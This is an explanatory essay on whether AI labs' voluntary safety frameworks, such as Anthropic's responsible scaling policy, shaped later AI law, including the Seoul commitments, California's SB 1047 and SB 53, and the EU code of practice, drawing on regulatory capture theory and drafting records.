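# Do early industry safety frameworks end up writing the later law?

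## What lab safety frameworks are and what counts as writing the law

Since 2023 the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as labs, have published documents on how they test those models for dangerous abilities and what they will do if they find any. No law required this when they started, but some laws now do. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish such a document and follow it, and New York and the European Union have adopted similar rules. Whether the labs in effect wrote these laws depends on what lawmakers took from the labs' documents, if anything, and on what evidence would show it, since two similar documents can draw on the same earlier source.

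### The three practices

A safety framework is a document in which a lab says how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. The lab names a level of dangerous ability in advance (a capability threshold), tests its models for that ability, and promises to take specified precautions if a model reaches it (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). Anthropic published the first framework, its responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own.

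In July 2025 in China, the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI released a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines". A model that comes near a yellow line needs stronger protection and more oversight before work continues. Crossing a red line can stop further development or public release. One red line in biology is lowering the barriers to obtaining and spreading harmful biological agents. The framework pairs it with two existing sets of test questions, WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, so that developers can track a model's scores.

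Model cards are published descriptions of a model's uses, limits and test results, and system cards are the longer versions that labs issue with major releases. OpenAI's system card for o1, a reasoning model from 2024, described outside testers' attempts to make the model misbehave and reported a "medium" risk rating for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A card covers what a company found in one model, whereas a framework sets out what it will do with all its models. An outsider checking whether a lab ran the tests it promised would normally start with the card.

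Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. For example, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 on thousands of hours of attempts to find a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that gets a guarded model to answer a range of forbidden questions. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also promised red-teaming in safety commitments they signed in December 2024.

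All of these began as voluntary public commitments, with no legal penalty for breaking them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), an assessment of several AI governance regimes, credits the labs with investing more in safety than any law required. It also rates voluntary commitments among the weakest regimes in its sample, because each company can revise its own commitments alone and has a market reason to loosen its standards when another lab does.

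### The legal forms a practice can enter

A statute is the firmest form of law. A legislature passes it, it binds companies directly, and undoing it usually takes another statute. An executive order is quicker to make but easier to undo, since a president can issue one alone and a successor can cancel it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety imposed reporting duties on labs whose models exceeded a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

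Codes of practice and technical standards are harder to classify because they are formally voluntary but have legal effects. Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's detailed code for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. But the EU AI Act puts binding duties on providers of models "with systemic risk", and Article 55(2) lets them use the code to show that they meet those duties. A company that refuses to sign has to show this by other means. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, have a stronger effect because following one creates a legal presumption of compliance.

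China has a similar arrangement. Its standard GB/T 45654-2025 is labelled "recommended" and covers 31 categories of risk. The compulsory Interim Measures of 2023 require providers of AI services capable of swaying public opinion to pass a security assessment before launch, and the standard supplies concrete criteria for that kind of assessment. Looking for industry influence only in statutes therefore misses a good deal of it, because much of the technical detail is in voluntary documents.

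### Three ways a practice can shape a law

In the lightest kind of borrowing, the law requires companies to publish a framework and specifies which subjects it must cover, but lets each company set its own thresholds and precautions. The labs' idea becomes law, but how strict that law is depends on what each lab writes in its framework.

Lawmakers can also borrow a framework's substance by writing its test, threshold or safeguard into the legal text. The EU code does this in part. Signatories must sort systemic risks into tiers by measurable capability, with at least one tier describing abilities that no current model has, and must set "trigger points" for further evaluation. The tiers resemble those in the labs' frameworks, but each company still sets its own boundaries between them.

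Finally, existing practice can become the most that the law requires. A rough test is whether any leading lab had to change anything on the day the law took effect. If none did, the law requires no more than those labs were already doing. Such a law can still raise standards at a company that never published a framework. It also means the leading labs are no longer free to abandon their current practices, which matters if competition weakens their voluntary promises. The worry is greater where an earlier draft had stricter requirements that were removed, or where the law comes with preemption, meaning that a higher level of government overrides stricter rules from a lower one.

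A single statute can require a framework, dictate part of its content, and go no further than what the labs already do. Judging whether a framework shaped the law therefore means looking at which provisions match and what the drafters considered and left out, not just counting resemblances.

### What would show influence

The order of events is the easiest evidence to collect on whether a company's policy shaped a law, and probably the weakest. Take an invented company, Alder, which publishes a policy in March promising to test whether its models can help people make pathogens and to hold back any model that fails. In October a state legislature passes a law requiring the same test. These dates fit a policy that led to the law, but they also fit a policy and a law that came from a common source. A university group might have proposed the test two years earlier, with one member going on to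 work on Alder's policy and another testifying to the legislative committee. In that case the law might have been the same if Alder had never existed. The bill may even have prompted the policy, if Alder published in March because its lobbyists knew that a bill was coming.

Shared sources like these are common in AI policy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, has published a survey of what the labs' frameworks have in common, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a report on thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites both, along with frameworks from Amazon, Google DeepMind and the Korean company Naver. A legislative aide could absorb the labs' ideas from such surveys without reading any lab's policy. This makes the companies' influence hard to separate from independent agreement. Zhang and colleagues write that governments increasingly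 use a model already widespread among leading companies, but also that jurisdictions are reaching similar conclusions independently, and both claims could be partly true.

Matching text is better evidence if the shared wording is unusual. If Alder's policy and the law both use the phrase "catastrophic risk", that proves almost nothing. If the law repeats an odd term that Alder coined, or a mistake that appears in Alder's policy but not in the university paper, copying is by far the most likely explanation. Even then, the match does not show who brought the wording into the law, because legislative staff borrow good definitions without being lobbied to.

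Statements by drafters are direct evidence on that point, but drafters have reasons of their own for naming or not naming a company. Officials also mention advice that they did not take. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, cite an analysis by a researcher named Love of 854 US federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, the binding text did not change. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. Statements from industry are weaker evidence still. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who later became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to fight the new federal railroad commission, predicting that it would come to share the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that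 the railroads controlled their regulator. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it proves only that one interested observer expected the railroads to gain that control.

The strongest evidence of influence is a change between drafts together with a record of who asked for it. If the committee's version of the bill requires an independent audit, Alder's letter asks the committee to delete the audit, and the next version has none, the deletion can be traced to a dated request from Alder, though it would still be worth checking whether a dozen universities asked for the same thing. This evidence can also reveal influence that leaves no matching text. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) recounts how California legislators hurried to pass a consumer privacy act in 2018 to head off a ballot initiative on the same subject. They relied partly on language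 from lobbyists, and industry groups worked to soften the bill rather than kill it. Such groups gain mostly by keeping provisions out of the final act, and comparing the act with company policies would not reveal those gains.

### Capture and useful expertise

Industry influence on regulation is not always harmful. When it is, it is usually called regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry bends regulation toward its own interests and away from the public's. The classic source is Stigler (1971), *The theory of economic regulation*, although the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears there, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Stigler, a Chicago economist, argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and run it mainly for their own benefit. The state can subsidize them, prop up their prices, hold back substitute products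 and, above all, keep out new competitors.

Stigler's test case was the weight limits that American states put on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. He predicted looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where railroads mostly carried goods over long distances, on which trucks could barely compete. All three predictions held across 48 states, and together the three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks. But Stigler only inferred the railroads' motives and influence from the correlation between long rail hauls and lenient truck limits.

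Later definitions of capture differ in how much they cover. Dal Bó's review of the field, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), gives a broad sense and a narrow one. In the broad sense, special interests affect state intervention in any form. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies manipulate the agencies meant to control them. Neither suits this case well, because the broad sense counts every successful letter to a committee as capture, while the narrow one leaves out both legislatures and industries with several competing firms.

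Carpenter and Moss offer a more usable definition of capture as regulation that an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs away from the public interest and toward its own. Demonstrating capture requires a falsifiable account of the public interest, evidence that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is not enough, because coincidence, official error or a sound public purpose could produce the same benefit. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a complete replacement, from weak capture, where the rules lose some of their value but still do net good.

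The public interest is difficult to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from the statutes Congress has passed, and calling it capture when special interests pull policy away from them. That works for an agency applying a law, but not here, where the law itself is suspected of being captured. The public interest then has to be inferred from something else, such as the purposes legislators declared at the outset or the recommendations of advisers with no stake in the outcome.

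Information capture is a separate idea. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term for gaining control over regulatory decisions through an excess of costly information. US agencies must consider every comment they receive. When well-funded parties send in large amounts of technical material, overstretched staff struggle to process it and poorer groups drop out, so the result tends to favor those who remain. This can happen even if nobody is trying to manipulate officials and they are determined to resist. Wagner's cases are environmental rules made by an agency. Legislators have no such duty to consider everything they are sent, so the idea probably fits the writing of codes and standards better than the passing of bills.

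But labs know things that regulators need. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, lists tasks such as checking training data for security flaws and making models resist jailbreaks, and argues that only the developer of a frontier model could take primary responsibility for them. In the formal model in Tai's *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, some industry activity only shifts a regulator's preferences, while other activity also supplies information that improves the rules. The model shows that the prospect of winning the regulator over can lead the industry to produce that information.

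A company can be both informative and self-serving in one letter, so what matters is the letter's effect. Its advice looks like expertise when people with no stake can check it and it holds up, when critics had the time and money to answer it, and especially when the company recommends duties it does not yet meet. It looks like capture when the change reduces the company's own obligations for no safety reason that anyone can state, or when the burden falls on rivals. Dickinson describes firms that promote their internal practices as "best practices" knowing that smaller competitors, or ones with different technology, will struggle to follow them. A threshold that exempts small firms partly addresses that complaint, though Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will eventually reach smaller companies too.

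The hardest case to judge is a company that supports a rule it already obeys. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noted in 1992 that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they had met them. He took this as a sign that the cost of compliance was keeping newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss answer that inertia, the many points at which American lawmaking can stall, or broad public support would also explain it. A lab's endorsement of a law resembling its own framework is similarly hard to interpret, and the most useful evidence is what the lab asked for in private and what the draft contained before it asked.

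## How company scaling policies became international commitments

About eight months after Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would have similar frameworks. Much of the idea came from outside the labs, and governments were asking for such policies almost as soon as the first one existed.

### Before the first policy

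On July 21, 2023, the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies made eight promises, which included red-teaming their models, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and encouraging outsiders to report flaws. They also promised to help users recognize AI-generated sound and images, publish their models' capabilities and limits, prioritize research on societal risks, and build AI to help with society's biggest problems. None of the eight promises set a level of danger at which a company would withhold a model, so a company could find something alarming in testing, report it, and release the model anyway without breaking its commitments.

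Some lab employees were already proposing something stronger. Two weeks earlier, Markus Anderljung of GovAI, an AI governance research institute, had published *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) with more than twenty co-authors, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that self-regulation was an important first step but that governments would have to intervene, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, misuse is hard to prevent after release, and capabilities spread quickly. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, rules requiring labs to register and report so that regulators could see what they were building, and enforcement powers, possibly including licenses. The standards they proposed to start with were risk assessment before release, outside scrutiny, release decisions based on the results, and monitoring afterwards.

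Lab staff were arguing for binding rules before their employers had frameworks to offer as a model. Licensing would have gone well beyond a duty to publish a framework. It would also have made the market harder to enter, and open-source developers objected on those grounds at the time. Stigler thought barriers to entry were what industries wanted most from regulation. One co-author, Jade Leung, who was then at OpenAI, later became chief technology officer of the UK's AI Safety Institute.

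### METR's idea and Anthropic's policy

Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy on September 19, 2023. A week later METR, a nonprofit evaluator then called ARC Evals, posted a general account of what such policies should contain. Although METR's post came second, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) credits METR with introducing the framework. It also mentions "emerging government policy proposals in the UK, EU, and US" as an influence, so Anthropic was drawing on draft regulation while hoping to influence regulators with its own policy.

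*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives the fullest account of what the originators of scaling policies wanted. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. He joined Anthropic full time in 2025, led the latest rewrite of its policy and is married to the company's president, so he has a personal stake in the subject, but he is frank about what went wrong.

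Karnofsky described three aims for the policies. First, a company that had publicly said a dangerous capability would require a safeguard would hurry to build that safeguard to avoid embarrassment. Second, the policies would help people agree on which capabilities were dangerous. Third, they would serve as a testbed for regulation, since a law is easier to pass when several companies already do what it requires. Karnofsky hoped lawmakers would treat the voluntary practices as a minimum if political will was strong, but if it was weak, the policies might be the best anyone could get. A large voluntary pause in AI development was not a core aim.

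Anthropic said much the same in public, so the intention to influence law is not in dispute. It hoped its policy would be a prototype for other companies and potentially "inform regulators about possible best practices". It also wanted an approach that was "exportable" and said it would keep sharing its findings with policymakers.

### One threshold, step by step

One threshold in version 2.2, called CBRN-3, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

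Anthropic first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested in full. A model qualified if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. It then went through comprehensive testing. If staff could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

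A model that crossed CBRN-3 needed two sets of safeguards, together called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The deployment safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model, and the security safeguards had to protect its weights from theft by non-state attackers. Anthropic would also check that the model did not already need ASL-4, the next level up. It could release the model once it had met these conditions. If it could not meet them in time, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until it could. Anthropic described the whole policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

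In May 2025 Anthropic turned on the ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. According to Karnofsky, more than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He calls this the "grey zone" and thinks it undermines the 2023 design's basic assumption that a model would at some point cross a recognizable line and governments would then react.

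Karnofsky does credit the rule with results. Making a model resist jailbreaks takes work from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts that Anthropic would have reached its current level of protection without something like the policy. But Anthropic also narrowed the security requirement in the month it first applied. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic explained that the weapons threat came from large numbers of users having access to an unguarded model, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier, before the requirement applied.

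### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British request

OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It scored models from low to critical in four areas: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards in place, a model had to score medium or lower to be released, and high or lower to be developed further. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published on May 17, 2024, defined "critical capability levels" and paired them with measures to protect model weights and limit misuse, which the company aimed to have working by early 2025.

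Both companies were following Anthropic's design, but they were also responding to the British government. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government asked leading labs to publish their safety policies. It also issued its own guide to good practice, which included "responsible capability scaling", a phrase close to the title of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the next summit, probably in part because of the deadline.

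### What the companies promised in Seoul

On May 21, 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen signatories included the large American labs, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China and two organizations from the United Arab Emirates. The policy archive AGORA reproduces the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The table compares the commitments with the version of Anthropic's policy in force at the time, as described in Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

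| | Anthropic's policy, first version | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers stronger measures | Capability levels that Anthropic defines | Thresholds that each company defines, using capabilities, estimated risk or other factors |
| Which measures follow | Safeguards specified for each level | Each company explains how it will choose them |
| If the measures are not ready | Pause development and deployment | In the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" |
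| If a reckless rival presses ahead | May loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" | No provision |
| Internal accountability | A Responsible Scaling Officer | Assigned roles and resources, with continuing review |

The international commitments have the same structure as Anthropic's policy. Both fix a threshold in advance, tie safeguards to it, set a rule for stopping and make someone inside the company responsible. The White House promises ten months earlier included none of these elements. Anthropic's specific levels and safeguards did not carry over, and signatories could set their thresholds wherever they liked, provided that they explained how.

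The Seoul text is the more demanding on two points. It has no exception for competition, whereas Anthropic's policy and METR's 2023 post both allowed for one. It also commits companies to taking input on thresholds from trusted parties, including their home governments "as appropriate".

The copying is plainer in a separate paragraph of the Seoul document, where the signatories affirm a list of current best practices. The list repeats the eight White House promises in the same order and in nearly the same words, including "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Two teams working independently would not have both written that phrase. The Seoul document essentially adds a scaling policy to the White House list.

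As the summit closed, 27 countries agreed to work on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The companies had already promised to publish their own thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

An earlier pledge gave reason to doubt the promises. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government test models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had reportedly not provided access. Companies have done better at publishing frameworks, but Williams and Freund counted twelve with frameworks in early 2026, including Anthropic, so by their count at least four of the original sixteen signatories still had none.

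### Version 3.0 drops the pause

Anthropic had been loosening parts of its policy for some time. In the first version, it promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, after Anthropic had finished one round three days late. It also replaced several fixed testing rules with general ones. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define evaluations for each level before reaching it. Most of these changes have sensible explanations, and testing methods did change quickly, but ASL-4 never got a clear definition.

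The large change came with version 3.0 on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic removed the language implying that it would stop if it could not keep risks acceptable. For each threshold, it now lists what it plans to do regardless of competitors and, separately, what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. The most expensive safeguard went into the industry list. It is security at roughly the level that RAND, an American research organization, calls SL4, which is meant to stop even state-level attackers from stealing model weights. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

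Anthropic's official reason for easing its safety restrictions is a collective action problem. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one pauses to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious one loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

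Karnofsky's reasons differ somewhat. He does not see the race as a coordination problem, because he thinks some companies near the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. He stresses feasibility. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to secure the company against states in that time without a pause that might last years. He also describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a crossed threshold would have had such serious consequences. He does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

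The timing supports his account of the pressure, at least. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, just as that threshold was about to apply, version 3.0 removed it and kept only a higher one. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, so the change may have been less sudden than it looks.

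Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later came to accept it. Their main worry was that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They gave this less weight than some critics did, because they had never expected the company to pause and the commitment had always had an escape clause. Version 2 had widened that clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

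The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund accept, and Karnofsky concedes, that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct it. This is the hardest criticism to answer, because a company that lets a conditional promise pass as a firm one gets credit for a commitment it has not made.

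Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. To some extent this had already happened. In 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks to say that their safeguards might depend on what other developers did.

They thought it better for Anthropic to admit to real constraints than to keep a promise nobody would honor, or to invoke the escape clause and then argue that the extra risk was small. They also valued Anthropic's additions. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report that assesses its models together, including some it uses only internally, and explains why it went ahead. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls public but not binding. Anthropic also promises a serious effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts at similar cost. They were concerned,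 however, that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and chooses what to redact.

### The revised policy in practice

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8, and the company still listed it as current on December 2, 2026. In it, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in various circumstances, but it commits to delay only if it has a clear lead in highly capable models or if all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk. It makes no commitment to delay if some competitors are careless and close behind, which is the situation that prompted the policy's rewrite.

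The new rules soon faced a test when Anthropic stated in a share-sale filing on November 10, 2026, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The threshold is roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include AI doing the research. Anthropic based the finding on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. It did not consider its newest released model to have met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

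Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold required, at minimum, security against theft by state-level attackers. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must research ambitious security projects, log and monitor its internal AI development, assess its models' alignment, build a red team better than its outside bug hunters, and report on all of this with external review. It finished the red-teaming goal in October, ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. These measures are useful, but none requires the company to wait. The old rule might not have made it wait in November either, because it applied to existing models rather than expected ones. But the old rule also treated the threshold as crossed if doubt remained unresolved, and Anthropic had just admitted to such a doubt.

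External review has gone better than Williams and Freund feared. METR, which had introduced scaling policies, assessed Anthropic's use of one in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with access to the unredacted report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic publicly reported a speedup of less than a factor of two, while METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review, and it kept METR from publishing its forecasts for future models, the evidence that matters most for the November decision.

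### A template that changed after lawmakers copied it

California's SB 53 became law five months before version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP was released. Williams and Freund list SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act among the rules for which company frameworks served as a foundation. Karnofsky more narrowly writes that requiring companies to have something like an RSP is a substantial part of the most promising regulation, but that as of February 2026 no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

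Even when a law copies the form of a company's framework, the company can later rewrite the content to reduce its obligations, except where the statute sets a minimum. Anthropic has also moved its statutory duties into a separate compliance document, so it can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) without changing the text it prepared for regulators.

The changes Anthropic made in version 3.0, both what it strengthened and what it dropped, also closely match the law. Williams and Freund observe that the new Risk Reports look broadly consistent with reports that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice already expected from companies. Anthropic also gave up the implied pause and state-proof security as unilateral commitments, and no law had required either. Anthropic may not have intended this match. But voluntary policy was supposed to go further than the law and lead lawmakers to raise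 their requirements, and on these two points it has stopped doing so.

As a result, future legislators who want security that can withstand state attackers have a weaker case, because they can no longer point to a leading lab that has promised it, only to one that recommends it for everyone. Karnofsky reports that policymakers care enormously about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry down, and that it is much easier to require what developers already do. The ASL-3 protections still meet that test.

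Karnofsky thinks regulators could conclude from the change either that the companies' statements about safety are empty or that the companies are admitting they cannot keep risks low without regulation. He considers both mostly true. The second obliges Anthropic to advocate for regulation, and Williams and Freund thought in early 2026 that it was doing less of this than its own reasoning called for. In November its chief executive proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The industry-wide list in the RSP is a convenient standard for judging those principles, because Anthropic wrote it and says that no company can be expected to meet it alone.

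## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 53 was the second attempt by Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, to regulate AI labs. His first bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, leaves release decisions to the labs and mainly requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it. Drafts, committee papers and hearing transcripts are public for both bills, so California is the best place to check what lawmakers took from the labs and what industry persuaded them to remove.

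### What SB 1047 would have required

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a staff analysis for a June 18 hearing, describes the bill partway through its passage. At that point, the bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 operations, roughly ten times the computing power behind any model of the day. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft and tampering, build a way to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be a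 serious crime for a person; or other harms of similar severity.

After training, the developer would have to assess whether the model could cause critical harm and add safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it commercially. From 2028, it would also need a certificate from an accredited auditor. A new Frontier Model Division would accredit the auditors and receive incident reports within 72 hours, and could revise the compute threshold from 2027. A five-member board, with one seat for the AI industry, would supervise the division. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones.

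Much of this resembles a lab's own framework, with tests chosen in advance and stated conditions for stopping. Committee staff wrote that the risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". A year later Wiener told the same committee that mandatory safety testing had seemed reasonable because all the large labs had already committed to it, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). But a framework leaves the final decision on whether a risk is acceptable to the lab, whereas SB 1047 would have let an auditor withhold a certificate and the Attorney General go to court.

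### What companies asked for in 2024

The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) had two practical objections to the version that reached the June hearing, and the committee acted on both. The first concerned an exemption for harmless models, which required a developer to certify that a model was safe before training it, when there was nothing yet to test. The committee agreed that this was confusing and abolished the exemption, so every covered model would carry the full duties, a result CalChamber is unlikely to have wanted. The second objection was that a developer could not shut down copies of an open-source model on other people's machines. The committee limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

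In the same round, the committee made the bill stricter. It made optional audits compulsory and replaced an instruction that developers "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a plain prohibition.

Industry did better in August. Anthropic had written to the legislature in July, offering to support the bill if lawmakers made changes that included dropping the new division and limiting the Attorney General's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The August amendments largely did both, and they replaced "reasonable assurance" with the softer standard of "reasonable care". The match between Anthropic's earlier request and these amendments is very strong evidence of influence, although other companies wanted some of the same changes. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that regulation of frontier models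 should be left to the federal government.

The version of SB 1047 that reached Newsom still had a board, third-party audits and the release ban. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July hearing, includes his veto message. He objected mainly that the bill targeted models by size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large one. He agreed that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and wanted rules with a firmer basis in evidence. SB 53 also targets models by size, and the changes made in response to the veto were mostly to lighten the duties.

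### The working group and the July draft

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. Wiener said the group included one of the most vocal opponents of SB 1047. While the group worked, SB 53 contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. CalChamber took no position on that version. The group published its final report on June 17, 2025, and within weeks Wiener added duties based on it to the bill.

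The report did not endorse any bill. Its principle was "trust but verify", and it recommended that labs disclose how they assess and reduce risks, citing the tobacco industry, which knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. It called third-party assessment essential because "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology". It also recommended mandatory incident reporting and protection for employees who reveal dangerous but legal conduct.

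The labs' own documents influenced the bill through this report. The working group had quoted Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which Google reported that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. It had also quoted an April 2025 system card in which OpenAI expected its models to cross its "high" threshold for biological threats in the near future. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noticed that both companies judged their models against thresholds, while the draft bill covered only testing procedures. Staff called such thresholds "ubiquitous" among developers, and Wiener agreed to require them. A lab would have to state its thresholds, how it would test for them, and what it would do when a model reached each one. This is the best-documented case of a lab practice becoming part of the bill, and the committee did not mention a request from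 any lab when it explained the change.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill from the start. They wrote that some of the required elements also mirrored an academic source, the Stanford Foundation Model Transparency Index, which the working group's report cited prominently.

The committee also added independent audits. From 2030, each large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to determine whether the company had substantially complied with its protocol and whether any part of the protocol was too unclear to tell. The committee allowed more than four years because commenters on the working group's draft had warned that the auditing industry was immature. Staff supported the requirement partly by citing New York's RAISE Act, which they believed also required audits. CalChamber's representative corrected them at the July 16 hearing, saying that New York's legislature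 had passed its bill without audits.

At that hearing the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, described the bill as a concession to an argument she often heard from companies, that they knew their products best. Under SB 53, she said, "they will be defining their own safety protocols", which they would then have to publish and follow.

### What changed by September

Lawmakers had narrowed the bill by early September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a second hearing on September 11, lists more than a dozen changes they had made "to address opposition concerns". The table shows the main ones.

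| | After the July hearing | September version, later enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Who can change which companies the law covers | The Attorney General, by regulation | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | On the company's website | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
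| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
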